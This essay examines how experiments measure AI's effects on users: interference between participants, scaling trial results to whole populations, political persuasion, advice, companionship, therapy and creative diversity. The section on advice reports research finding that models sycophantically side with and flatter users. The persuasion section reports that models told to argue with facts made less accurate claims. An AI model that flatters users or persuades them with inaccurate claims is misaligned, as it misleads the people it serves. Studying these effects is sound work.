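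Heckman and colleagues also used a model to predict what would happen if everyone went to college. At fixed wages, high-school graduates with ten years' experience would earn about 31% more with a degree. If the whole population had degrees, they would earn about 71% less than they actually did. Compared with a world in which nobody attends, however, universal college gave a large gain, so the answer depends heavily on the baseline. These predictions are for situations far outside any data, and the exact figures deserve little trust. For people who were undecided about college, the fixed-wage and adjusting-wage estimates were identical, because wages do not change when only a few people change their minds.

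### A clean trial in a population full of spillovers

Felton distinguishes two no-interference assumptions. Sample non-interference means that no participant's treatment affects another participant, while population non-interference means that nobody's treatment affects anybody else, whether or not they are in the trial. Researchers often defend a trial by pointing out that the participants could not have influenced one another, but Felton shows that this defence supports only the first assumption.

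Suppose researchers recruit one translator from each of 500 towns, and translators compete only within their own town. Participants can't take work from one another, so sample non-interference holds. But population non-interference fails, because each participant still competes with local translators outside the trial, whose use of AI affects her earnings. The trial accurately estimates the effect of AI on one translator at the current adoption rate, but not what would happen if the town's other translators also adopted it.

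*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports experiments in which an online retail platform tested seven uses of generative AI, six of them by randomising consumers. The experiments had between 30,000 and 13 million subjects, but by the paper's rough calculation the treated consumers were still only a small fraction of the platform's users. Most of the experiments were short, and the AI mostly worked in the background. These conditions make interference between subjects less likely, which helps the accuracy of the estimates, but they also mean that an experiment on millions of people can still estimate the effect of small-scale use. For instance, some of the extra sales may have come from competing shops, and those sales would not increase total spending in the economy.

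People can also affect one another without meeting, if they use the same AI system. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes how this could happen on a video platform whose recommendation model learns from all users' behaviour. If the treatment leads some users to watch certain videos more, the model may rank those videos higher for the control group too. The platform updated its models in batches, which delayed such effects but did not rule them out. An AI assistant could link its users in the same way if its developer retrains it on their conversations.

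### Interference within groups

If anyone can affect anyone in any way, researchers can't estimate much. They usually make progress by assuming partial interference, which means that people affect others in their own group, such as a school or a firm, but nobody outside it. Researchers can then treat each group as a small separate population and compare groups with different adoption rates. Many also assume stratified interference, which means that the share of treated people in the group matters, but not which people are treated. The translators' formula makes this assumption because it includes p but not which translators are treated. The assumption would be wrong for a team in which the manager's use of AI changes everybody's work but the intern's changes nobody's.

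Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens (2017), in *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference*, concluded that when researchers do not know who affects whom, an ordinary trial estimates the expected average treatment effect. For each way the randomisation could have turned out, a participant's effect is the difference her own treatment would make to her outcome if everyone else's treatment stayed as assigned. The expected average treatment effect is the average of these effects over all participants, and then over all the ways the randomisation could have turned out. It is the typical effect of one person's own treatment under the conditions of that experiment.

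In the translators' example this comes to +2 at any adoption rate (strictly, +2 plus γ/n, because each translator slightly changes p herself). In other cases it can vary with the adoption rate. Suppose an assistant makes no difference to non-users, but its benefit to users shrinks as more people have it, so that outcome = a + z(3 − 2p). A trial with very few users estimates a gain of 3, a trial that treats half the population estimates 2, and the global effect is 1. All three numbers are correct because they measure different effects.

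Sävje and colleagues proved that, if interference is limited, the usual estimate, the difference between the two groups' averages, gets close to the expected average treatment effect in large samples. They count two participants as linked if some participant's treatment affects them both. Let d be the average number of links per participant, counting a link to oneself, so d is 1 without interference. If a coin flip decides the treatment of each of n participants, the error shrinks at least as fast as √(d/n). With 10,000 participants and d at 100, √(d/n) is 0.1, the same as for 100 participants who do not affect one another. Standard confidence intervals do not account for this loss of precision and can be much too narrow.

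The proof holds only if d grows more slowly than the sample. A single participant who affects everyone, such as a team leader who sets all the deadlines, breaks this condition, because one coin flip could then shift every outcome. The proof also doesn't cover the translators' formula, in which everyone affects everyone, but the trial still yields +2 because each person's influence on p is very small.

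Interference can also hide a benefit completely. In an example from Sävje and colleagues, each person's outcome equals the number of people treated. If a trial treats 500 of 1,000 participants, everyone's outcome is 500, and the estimated effect is zero. Treating everyone instead of no one would raise each person's outcome from 0 to 1,000.

An ordinary trial still can't estimate the global effect, meaning the effect of treating everyone rather than no one. Sävje and colleagues cite a proof by Basse and Airoldi that, under similar conditions, no estimator reliably approaches this effect as the sample grows, even when researchers know who affects whom.

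### Conditions for scaling up a user-level result

If all of the following hold, the average effect in a user-level trial is also the effect of giving the assistant to the whole population:

1. One person's use of AI does not change anyone else's outcome, inside or outside the trial.
2. The population outcome is an average of individual outcomes, or a total.
3. The participants and their tasks resemble those of the population.
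4. The control group lives under the conditions the population would face without the assistant.
5. The trial lasts as long as the period the claim covers.
6. Participants use the same version of the AI system as the population will.

If only some people adopt the assistant, their number and their average gain matter too.

Researchers can check for interference by looking at untreated people. In the field experiment *Directional AI Advice* (2026), some patients had access to a chatbot, and the researchers tested whether this changed the care of the same physicians' patients without access. They found no such spillover, but warned that physicians might have learned from one another, which would have changed the comparison group too and made spillovers look smaller than they were. Where researchers know who is in contact with whom, they can compare untreated participants who happened to have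 many treated contacts with otherwise similar ones who had few. *Finite-Sample Valid Randomization Tests for Monotone Spillover Effects* (2025) offers tests for cases where more exposure should push outcomes in one direction.

Another test for interference can be used when an experiment puts people into groups at random. If people don't affect one another, outcomes should be no more alike within groups than across them, after accounting for treatment. Fu, Samii and Wang (2026), in *Inference for Group Interaction Experiments*, use a correlation within groups as evidence of interference. This would not work with existing teams, whose members may have been alike from the start. None of these tests would detect an influence that reaches everybody equally, such as a fall in the price of translations. To detect that, researchers have to compare places or periods with different adoption rates.

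An outcome counts as an average if the population figure is the mean or sum of one number for each person. The average test score qualifies, but the winner of an election and the diversity of a set of stories do not. The gap between strong and weak pupils is an intermediate case because it depends only on individual scores, but the average effect on all pupils does not determine it. A trial therefore has to report the effect on each group.

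*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends measuring participants' expertise and AI literacy before randomisation and reporting how the sample differs from the target population. Reweighting the sample can correct some of these differences, but it cannot recover the effect on a task that never occurred in the trial, however much data there is. Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues (2026), in *From More to Better*, give the example of a two-week trial of a coding agent that covers routine debugging, after which users start using the agent to move code between systems.

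It has become harder to keep AI out of the control group. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, points out that search engines increasingly contain AI, so a control group with ordinary internet access may be using it too. Participants may also use a commercial chatbot after hours. Activity logs or screen recordings can show how often this happens. AI use in the control group makes the estimated effect too small if the claim is about AI as a whole. But if the claim is about replacing last year's assistant with this year's, the correct control group is people who use last year's assistant.

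Without an AI system, a public institution would usually rely on its rules and human judgement, an alternative that *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) discusses as the "bureaucratic counterfactual". For software that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date, the counterfactual is the judge's own discretion. Liu and colleagues add that such tools often arrive together with other reforms, so a before-and-after comparison mixes the effects of both. A trial can also misjudge the counterfactual by taking an assistant away from people who have relied on it for two years. They keep the habits they formed in that time and may do worse than people who never had one.

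Trial length matters because a person's earlier use of a tool can affect their later behaviour, much as interference lets one person's use affect another's. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) treats conversations with language models this way, with what a user types and what the model answers changing how both behave later. A short trial may capture users' enthusiasm for a new tool, or their clumsiness before they learn to use it. Plotting the effect week by week is a simple check. If it is still rising or falling when the trial ends, the final average is a poor forecast. A flat line is more reassuring, although a few flat weeks cannot rule out a slow change, such as the loss of a skill.

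The version of the system matters because models change during trials and between them. *Principles and Guidelines* advises researchers to fix the model version for the length of a study, and cites interviews by Paskov and colleagues in which 16 practitioners described how hard it is to study models that change so fast. Fixing the version makes the result easier to interpret, but the result may not hold for later versions. Chou and colleagues describe a cheaper first step than repeating the trial, in which a company runs the old and the new model on the same live requests and shows users only the old model's answers. This test shows whether the answers have improved, but not what users would do with better ones.

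Even at a single moment, "using AI" covers many products and habits. Felton cites a result by VanderWeele and Hernán that, in such cases, the estimate is an average of the different versions' effects, weighted by how common each version is in the study. A population with a different mix of versions will have a different average effect, even if each version's effect is the same as in the study.

*Principles and Guidelines* also supplies a template for a well-scoped claim, which includes the population and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the change, the human outcome, the counterfactual and the study period. Filling it in covers most of the list above, but the template has no separate entry for the share of other people who were using AI at the time. Adding one would help, because in the example with the shrinking benefit, a change in that share alone lowered the result from 3 to 2.

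### What user-level trials establish despite interference

An experiment can estimate a meaningful effect even when its subjects affect one another. Sävje and colleagues give the example of voter mobilisation experiments, which commonly assume that voters do not affect one another, although there is growing evidence that they do within households and neighbourhoods. These experiments still estimate the average effect of contacting one more voter in a campaign like the one in the experiment. Sävje and colleagues argue that Imbens and Rubin severely exaggerate the problem when they write in their textbook that "causal inference is generally impossible without no-interference assumptions".

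Readers of a study often want to know this. A translator deciding whether to buy an assistant cannot change the adoption rate, so +2 is the right number for her. It is also roughly right for a small programme, for the same reason that the estimates of Heckman and colleagues agreed for people undecided about college. An agency that trains 200 translators in a country of 50,000 will hardly affect the price of a translation.

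A user-level result can also set a limit on the global effect if researchers know the direction of the spillovers. Suppose other people's use never makes anyone worse off. Then users do at least as well when everybody has the assistant as they did in the trial, and non-users do no better when nobody has it than they did in the trial. The global effect is the difference between those two situations, so it must be at least as large as the trial's estimate. Vaccination is the usual example, since protecting one person tends to protect others. If other people's use never makes anyone better off, then by the same argument the global effect can be no larger than the trial's estimate. Both limits hold whatever the adoption rate was during the trial.

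An upper limit is most useful when the trial finds little effect. If an assistant gives its users no advantage over their rivals, and its spread can only make competition harder, researchers can conclude that universal adoption will not raise average earnings. After a result of +2, the limit is much less informative, because the global effect might be +1.9 or −1. A plausible range for the size of the spillover narrows the possibilities. If γ lies between −0.5 and 0, the global effect of the translators' assistant lies between +1.5 and +2, and the trial's result is a good enough prediction for most purposes.

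For many uses of AI at work, nobody knows the direction of the spillovers beforehand. A programmer who writes code faster may give colleagues more tools to reuse but also more code to review. If these effects differ between teams, neither limit applies, and researchers have to measure the spillovers.

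## Experiments on single users: persuasion, advice and companionship

In political persuasion, the direction of some of the spillover is obvious, because rival campaigns push the same voters in opposite directions. In experiments on AI persuasion, a participant usually talks to one chatbot about one issue, with nobody arguing the other side, and the researchers measure how far the participant's opinion moves.

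In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested political persuasion with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, the average condition moved opinions by 9.4 points. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them by an estimated 15.9 points. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

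These are points on an agreement scale, so 9.4 points does not mean that 9.4% of people changed sides. The same average could come from many people agreeing slightly more with a policy or from a few changing their minds completely.

Tailoring the arguments to the participant added only about 0.4 points. Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence worked better, raising the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, but it also made the most persuasive models less accurate. With that instruction, 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, against 78% with other instructions. This loss of accuracy matters for society, and the opinion scores don't measure it. If rival campaigns both use such models, their effects on the vote may cancel out, but voters will still hear false claims from both sides.

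An effect that is large compared with no persuasion might still be smaller than a skilled person's. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared newer models with four kinds of human persuader in typed conversations about ten British policy questions. Participants did not know whether their partner was human. The debaters among the persuaders had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the questions, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

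| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | Lead of the AI models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The models' lead seems to come from how much they write. They averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to human message length and speed, their lead over the debaters, who by then had received about eight hours of coaching, disappeared. This suggests the advantage may be smaller in spoken conversation, which these experiments did not test.

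The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

### Whether changed attitudes lead to action

Elections depend on what people do, which opinion scores may not predict well. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate website. The persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in a first experiment and 19.7 in a second, compared with a chat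 about a neutral topic. In the first experiment, participants also gave about eight pence more to the organisation behind the petition.

So AI changed both attitudes and behaviour, but the size of one effect did not predict the size of the other. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it had a correlation of 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. With so few conditions, these figures are imprecise, and the true correlations could be moderate. Still, arguing with facts about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies at changing attitudes and the worst at getting signatures. It raised signing by 16 points, compared with 24 for a strategy that combined all the others.

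These correlations compare conditions rather than individuals. Inferring from them that people whose opinions changed were no more likely to sign would be an ecological fallacy. But a further analysis suggests that the two effects occurred largely in different people. Attitudes changed mostly among those who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mostly among those who already had. A campaign may therefore gain more from a chatbot that gets its supporters to vote than from one that converts opponents, and a study that measures only attitudes would not detect that gain.

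Effects on donations were also large at first and then faded. In the study with the expert persuaders, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years raised it by 7 pence. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered the same people a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the conversation with Claude nor the one with a canvasser had a detectable effect on what they gave.

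### From a conversation to an election result

To get from such results to an electorate, researchers need several more quantities:

votes moved = (people reached × share who engage × effect per person × share that lasts) − votes displaced or cancelled

The effect per person must be a change in votes among people who engage, but none of the experiments above measured votes. Displaced votes are those the campaign would have won from the same people anyway, for instance with leaflets. Cancelled votes are those opponents win back. All the numbers in the following table are invented for illustration.

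| | A campaign's own chatbot | An assistant people already use |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share who discuss the election with it | 1% | 20% |
| Votes changed per 100 people who do | 10 | 2 |
| Share that lasts until election day | 40% | 40% |
| Votes moved before subtraction | 400 | 1,600 |
| Votes displaced or cancelled | 250 | 600 |
| Votes moved | 150 | 1,000 |

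A persuasion experiment provides evidence about the effect per person and, if there is a follow-up, about the share that lasts. The other quantities require different evidence. The 40% is close to what remained after a month in the 2025 experiments. With the share that remained in the September 2026 follow-up, roughly 15%, the campaign's 400 votes would become 150 before any subtraction, so the date of the conversation matters a great deal. Because of the subtraction, the effect of widespread use can differ from the effect of one conversation. If both sides have equally good chatbots and reach the same voters, the net effect on the result could be close to zero, even though every conversation works as well as it did in the experiment.

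The multiplication also assumes that the people who engage respond like the people in the experiment, which may not be true. Someone who chooses to chat with a candidate's bot may already support the candidate, so the chat wouldn't change their choice, though it might make them more likely to vote.

Because an election result depends on a threshold, the effect of these votes also depends on who casts them and where. A voter who switches candidates changes the margin by two votes, while a supporter who would otherwise have stayed home changes it by one. If the campaign's 150 votes all come from switchers in one district, they can overturn any lead of less than 300. If they are spread evenly over 50 districts, each district gets only three.

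### The cost of getting voters to listen

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to measure some of the missing quantities. They used a distinction from political science between two steps of persuasion: a voter must first "receive" a message, and can then "accept" it or not. Most AI experiments study only the second step, because they pay participants to read what the model writes.

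Two survey experiments with 10,417 people tested the "accept" step, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The chatbots were about as persuasive as videos of human advocates, including real campaign advertisements. In the first experiment, the chatbot and a video each raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points immediately. Five weeks later, the effect of each was about 5 points.

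For the "receive" step, they bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a chatbot. Of 8,253 users who saw one version, which offered a dollar for taking part, 73 exchanged at least two messages with it, or fewer than one in a hundred. Depending on the method of recruitment, a conversation cost between $2.39 and $3.68. Dividing by the lasting effect of 5 points gives $48 to $74 per persuaded voter. Ordinary campaigning came to $100. (A "persuaded voter" here is someone who changed their view on a policy, which is not the same as a vote.)

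The comparison depends heavily on two assumptions. Chen and colleagues assumed that a chatbot would be as effective in real life as in the survey, but that an advertisement would keep only 1% of its survey effect. That was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked, and the median was 14%. The researchers chose the low figure because field experiments have often found minimal effects of campaigning and because experts tend to overestimate persuasion, which are reasonable grounds for caution. But with the median estimate, an advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter instead of $100, far less than the chatbot.

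On Chen and colleagues' other figures, a chatbot becomes the cheaper option only if a conversation keeps at least 48 times as much of its survey effect as an advertisement does. Voluntary conversations may well keep more, since people attend to a chat they have started and ignore many advertisements, but nobody has shown that the difference is close to 48-fold. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that they might be overstating the chatbots' effect, and noted that the people they recruited through surveys were more willing to engage than those recruited through Meta.

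They concluded in May 2025 that chatbots did not yet pose a substantially greater threat than existing methods of mass persuasion. Part of the basis for that conclusion is now out of date. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) repeated the survey experiments with 19,145 participants and seven newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. On immigration, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points on average, against 13.5 for the human video. On the minimum wage, they moved opinion by 13.6 points, against an estimated 5.9 for the video. The second comparison is weaker because a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so the researchers adjusted a figure from their earlier study.

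These models now have successors, and the results concern only the "accept" step. If the lasting effect of a conversation has also grown to one and a half times that of an advertisement, the 48-fold difference falls to about 32-fold, but willing listeners are still just as scarce.

The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes a general argument from this scarcity. In the formula for votes moved, doubling the number of people exposed moves as many votes as doubling the effect on each person. But exposure varies much more in practice. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. The AI experiments fit this argument, since the best combination Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 was only 1.7 times as persuasive as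 their average one.

The same argument gives a reason for more concern as chatbot use grows. People who already consult an assistant every day have completed the "receive" step without any effort from those who want to influence them. In the second column of the invented example, each conversation with the assistant is a fifth as persuasive as one with the campaign's chatbot, but the assistant moves more votes because 20 times as many people talk to it about the election. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, some of them about politics. A rival campaign would also find it hard to offset a political lean in an assistant that most voters use. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the models could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone had equal access to the models.

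My figure of two votes per hundred could also be much too high. Everyday assistants are not normally instructed to persuade, so the effects from the experiments do not carry over to them.

No one yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain a persuasive effect that otherwise fades within months. Still, a slight political lean in a widely used assistant could matter more than a campaign chatbot with record persuasion scores, and experiments that pay people to listen cannot show which matters more.

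### Advice and the choice of counterfactual

What an AI conversation replaces matters just as much outside election campaigns. Tappin, who also worked on the persuasion experiments, argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026) that what people would have done without a chatbot can affect whether it helps or harms them, as well as by how much. Tappin gives the example of factual questions. In two experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety, people who used ChatGPT ended up with more accurate beliefs than people who looked nothing up, and about as accurate as people who searched the internet. Results have been mixed when chatbots were compared with reading material by scientific organisations, and the chatbots sometimes did worse. Most of these experiments used old models, so the exact ranking may have changed.

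Personal advice is a harder case because there is often no correct answer to compare with. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users and flatter them too much. They first tested 11 models on questions from people seeking advice. The models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than humans did. The questions included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where strangers judge personal disputes. Forum users had sided against the poster in all of these, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

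They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI reply that endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own over eight turns with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. On a seven-point scale, those who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point (25%) more "in the right" and half a point (10%) less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects on willingness to repair the relationship were roughly two to three times as large in the imagined disputes, which is a reason to prefer the live conversations as a guide to real use.

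Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to make their models less sycophantic. This claim about the market is plausible, but the experiments measured only the user preferences it is based on.

The experiment estimates the difference between two kinds of AI. Tappin objects that this is not the effect of using sycophantic AI instead of whatever people normally do after a quarrel, such as complaining to a spouse or a friend. In one experiment, the non-sycophantic model was told to answer as someone who found the user's actions "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which is harsher than most friends would be. The live results imply average ratings of roughly 5.2 with the sycophantic model and 4.2 with the other. These results are compatible with the sycophantic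 model making people either more or less self-righteous than a chat with a loyal friend would have. It made them more so if the friend would have left them at 4.5, and less so if the friend would have left them at 5.5.

The human baseline for the 49% has a similar limitation, since it came from strangers on the internet and advice columnists, who have no friendship to protect. The experiment still gives developers the comparison they need, between two versions of a model, when deciding whether to make it less sycophantic. Finding out whether AI advice has made a country's people worse at apologising requires the other comparison.

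A population-level claim would also have to account for the other person in the quarrel, who may be asking a chatbot too. Suppose that each of two people has a 50% chance of apologising, independently of the other, and that one apology is enough to make peace. They then make peace 75% of the time. If AI advice lowers one person's chance of apologising to 45%, they make peace 72.5% of the time. If it lowers both people's chances to 45%, they make peace just under 70% of the time. The experiment enrolled only one side of each conflict. It also measured intentions, so it did not establish whether anyone apologised less.

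The choice of counterfactual also matters in law. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative AI techniques that cause significant harm by leading people to a decision "that they would not have otherwise taken". Tappin found nothing in the Act or its guidelines that specifies what "otherwise" means. A regulator might compare the user with someone who had no AI, used a different version of the same system, or got the same advice from a website, and could reach a different verdict depending on the comparison.

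### Companionship and therapy

In one experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), participants spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot built on GPT-3, chatting with a stranger online, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell by about the same amount after talking to the chatbot or the stranger, and did not fall after watching YouTube or doing nothing. The researchers excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited for failing a comprehension check, but the results were similar with them included.

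In other experiments in the same paper, a chatbot built on GPT-4 reduced loneliness more than writing in a journal did, and people who talked to a chatbot daily for a week were less lonely on most days than people who did not. AI companions reduced loneliness more than watching a video or doing nothing for fifteen minutes, but no more than talking to a stranger, so whether they seem to help depends on the comparison. None of the experiments compared them with spending an evening with friends.

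A longer trial by Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues at the University of British Columbia had less favourable results. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, some texted a first-year student they did not know, some chatted with "Sam", a chatbot designed to be a supportive friend, and some wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student were less lonely afterwards. The chatbot was no better than the journal at reducing loneliness, though students were in a less negative mood after using it.

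The two sets of results may both be right. The first experiment measured how people felt straight after a conversation, while the trial measured loneliness after two weeks, and a chat can briefly improve someone's mood without giving them a lasting friendship. The participants also differed. Students in their first term have many people around them to meet, and the researchers suggest that a chatbot might do more for isolated elderly people.

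The texting trial also illustrates a spillover that a study of single users would miss. When two lonely students text each other, both may benefit. If one switches to a chatbot, the other loses a partner, and comparing the first student's mood before and after would not show that loss. Widespread use could so change the alternatives to chatbots, since, as Tappin remarks, the friend someone would have called might be busy with a chatbot of their own.

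Therapy trials often compare treatment with a waiting list. In a 2025 randomised trial that Tappin describes, people with clinical-level symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder spent four weeks using Therabot, a chatbot that experts had trained for mental health treatment. Their symptoms improved significantly more than those of a control group who received no treatment but knew they were waiting for Therabot. Critics objected that being on a waiting list may make symptoms worse, which would exaggerate the benefit. The university's press release and some news coverage suggested that Therabot rivalled human therapy, although the trial had no group with a human therapist.

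A waiting list may be the right comparison for some patients, because therapists are scarce and the alternative to a chatbot can be months of waiting. Across a whole population, the chatbot's average effect depends on what its users would otherwise have had. Suppose a therapy chatbot leaves people 4 points better on a symptom scale than no treatment, but 3 points worse than a human therapist. If 70% of its users would otherwise have had no treatment and 30% would have seen a therapist, the average effect is a gain of 1.9 points (0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 3). If those shares are reversed, it is a loss of 0.9 points. If being on a waiting list also makes symptoms 2 points worse than no treatment, a trial that uses one as its comparison would show a gain of 6 points in either case.

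More trials of the same kind would not supply the missing shares. Tappin recommends borrowing methods from research on what social media replaced, such as time-use diaries and experiments in which people give up a product for a while. Each method has gaps, since digital records do not show what people would have done offline, and people's own accounts of what they would have done instead are often unreliable.

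## Experiments that compare individual quality with collective diversity

In creative work, AI can improve what each person produces while reducing collective diversity, meaning how much a population's works differ from one another.

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, found this combination in an online experiment with 293 people in the United Kingdom. Each person wrote an eight-sentence adventure story for teenagers and young adults. They were randomly assigned to three groups. One wrote without AI, the second could request a three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and the third could request up to five. About 88% of those who could ask for an idea did so. Another 600 people, who didn't know which writers had access to AI, then rated the stories for novelty and "usefulness", meaning roughly how suitable a story was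 for its readers and for publication.

| Change compared with no AI | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (0–100) | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

The similarity scores come from text embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. Doshi and Hauser compared each story's embedding with the average for the other stories in its group. AI ideas raised the typical story's score by less than one point out of 100, but that is about a tenth of the 8.1-point range between the lowest and highest scores in the group without AI. The stories also moved about 5% closer to the AI's ideas, which suggests that writers stuck to the ideas they were given.

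Doshi and Hauser had tested the writers' creativity beforehand by asking them for ten words as different from each other as possible. With up to five AI ideas, the low scorers' stories became 10.7% more novel, while the high scorers' stories hardly changed.

Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer has a reason to use AI but the range of stories shrinks as more writers do. The translators who all bought an assistant were in a similar position, but worse off because they competed with one another. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, the writers worked alone, and nobody's story depended on what the others did. A user-level result can therefore fail to describe the population even without interference.

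### How diversity changes as adoption grows

Doshi and Hauser compared groups in which everybody or nobody had access to AI. For adoption rates in between, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, define the diversity of a set as the average difference between two works drawn from it at random. If a share x of people use AI, both works come from people working alone with probability (1 − x)², both come from AI users with probability x², and there is one of each with probability 2x(1 − x). Diversity at adoption rate x is therefore

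D(x) = (1 − x)²·D(human) + x²·D(AI-assisted) + 2x(1 − x)·(difference between the two sets)

The last bracket is the average difference between a work made without AI and a work made with it. Average quality follows a simpler rule, because each work has its own rating:

Q(x) = (1 − x)·Q(human) + x·Q(AI-assisted)

Quality changes linearly as adoption grows, while diversity follows a curve. Suppose that D(human) is 0.6, D(AI-assisted) is 0.3, the difference between the two sets is 0.6, and AI raises the average rating of a work from 5 to 5.5.

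| Adoption rate | Pairs in which both works are AI-assisted | Diversity | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.600 | 5.00 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.597 | 5.05 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.525 | 5.25 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.300 | 5.50 |

In this example, two works become more alike only if both are AI-assisted, and at 10% adoption that happens in one pair in a hundred. A pilot in which a tenth of the writers use AI therefore reduces the diversity of the whole collection by 0.003. Extrapolating that loss in a straight line gives a fall of 0.03 at full adoption, but the true fall is 0.3, because the last tenth of writers to adopt AI reduce diversity 19 times as much as the first tenth. Extrapolating in a straight line does give the right answer for quality.

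A pilot can even show diversity rising when full adoption would lower it. If the difference between the two sets is 0.7 instead of 0.6, the first AI-assisted works add something new to the collection. Diversity rises to 0.615 at 10% adoption and peaks at 0.62 at 20%, but falls to 0.3 when everybody uses AI.

Researchers can avoid these errors without a larger trial. They need to compare the AI users' works with one another, the non-users' works with one another, and the two sets with each other, then put the three averages into the formula. By contrast, researchers studying the translators could not learn the effect of full adoption from any trial inside a single market.

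But the formula doesn't account for how people respond to one another, because it treats each person's work as the same at any adoption rate. Writers who notice that the market is full of similar stories might write something different, or they might copy whatever sells. Either response would change the three averages as adoption grew.

### Dividing the work between people and AI

Nguyen and colleagues collected works in two domains. In one, people proposed a creative scientific hypothesis, for example about why stars might be disappearing from the sky one by one. In the other, they wrote a story of three to five sentences containing three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Each domain had four tasks and 11 ways of dividing the labor between a person and an AI system, with about 50 works for each combination, or 4,400 in all. Other people rated whether each work was usable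 and how creative it was.

The following table describes the results when everybody used the same model, Qwen3-235B.

| Ideas | Draft | Final version | Diversity at full adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | Person | The baseline |
| AI | AI | AI (the person copies it) | Far below the baseline |
| AI | AI | Person | Below the baseline, but above copying |
| Person | Person | AI | Below the baseline, but above copying |
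| Person | AI | AI | Lower than when AI supplies only the ideas |
| AI | Person | Person | Above the baseline for hypotheses, slightly below it for stories |

Copying raised average quality the most and saved the most time, which made it the most attractive arrangement for an individual, but it was also the worst for diversity. In a further check, three people sorted sets of 20 hypotheses into groups that expressed the same or a very similar idea. They found an average of 7.5 groups in the sets that people had written alone, but fewer than two in the sets written by GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model.

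Nguyen and colleagues simulated most adoption rates by mixing works from people who had to use AI with works from people who couldn't, rather than observing adoption spread through a population. To test this method, they let three new groups of 50 people choose whether to use AI. In the group that could copy a finished hypothesis, half chose to use AI. The diversity of that group's works was 84% of the human-only level, close to the 83% that mixing predicted. In the check with the sorted hypotheses, sets made up entirely of copied answers were about a third as diverse as human sets. Going from half to full adoption would therefore reduce diversity about three times as much as going from none to half.

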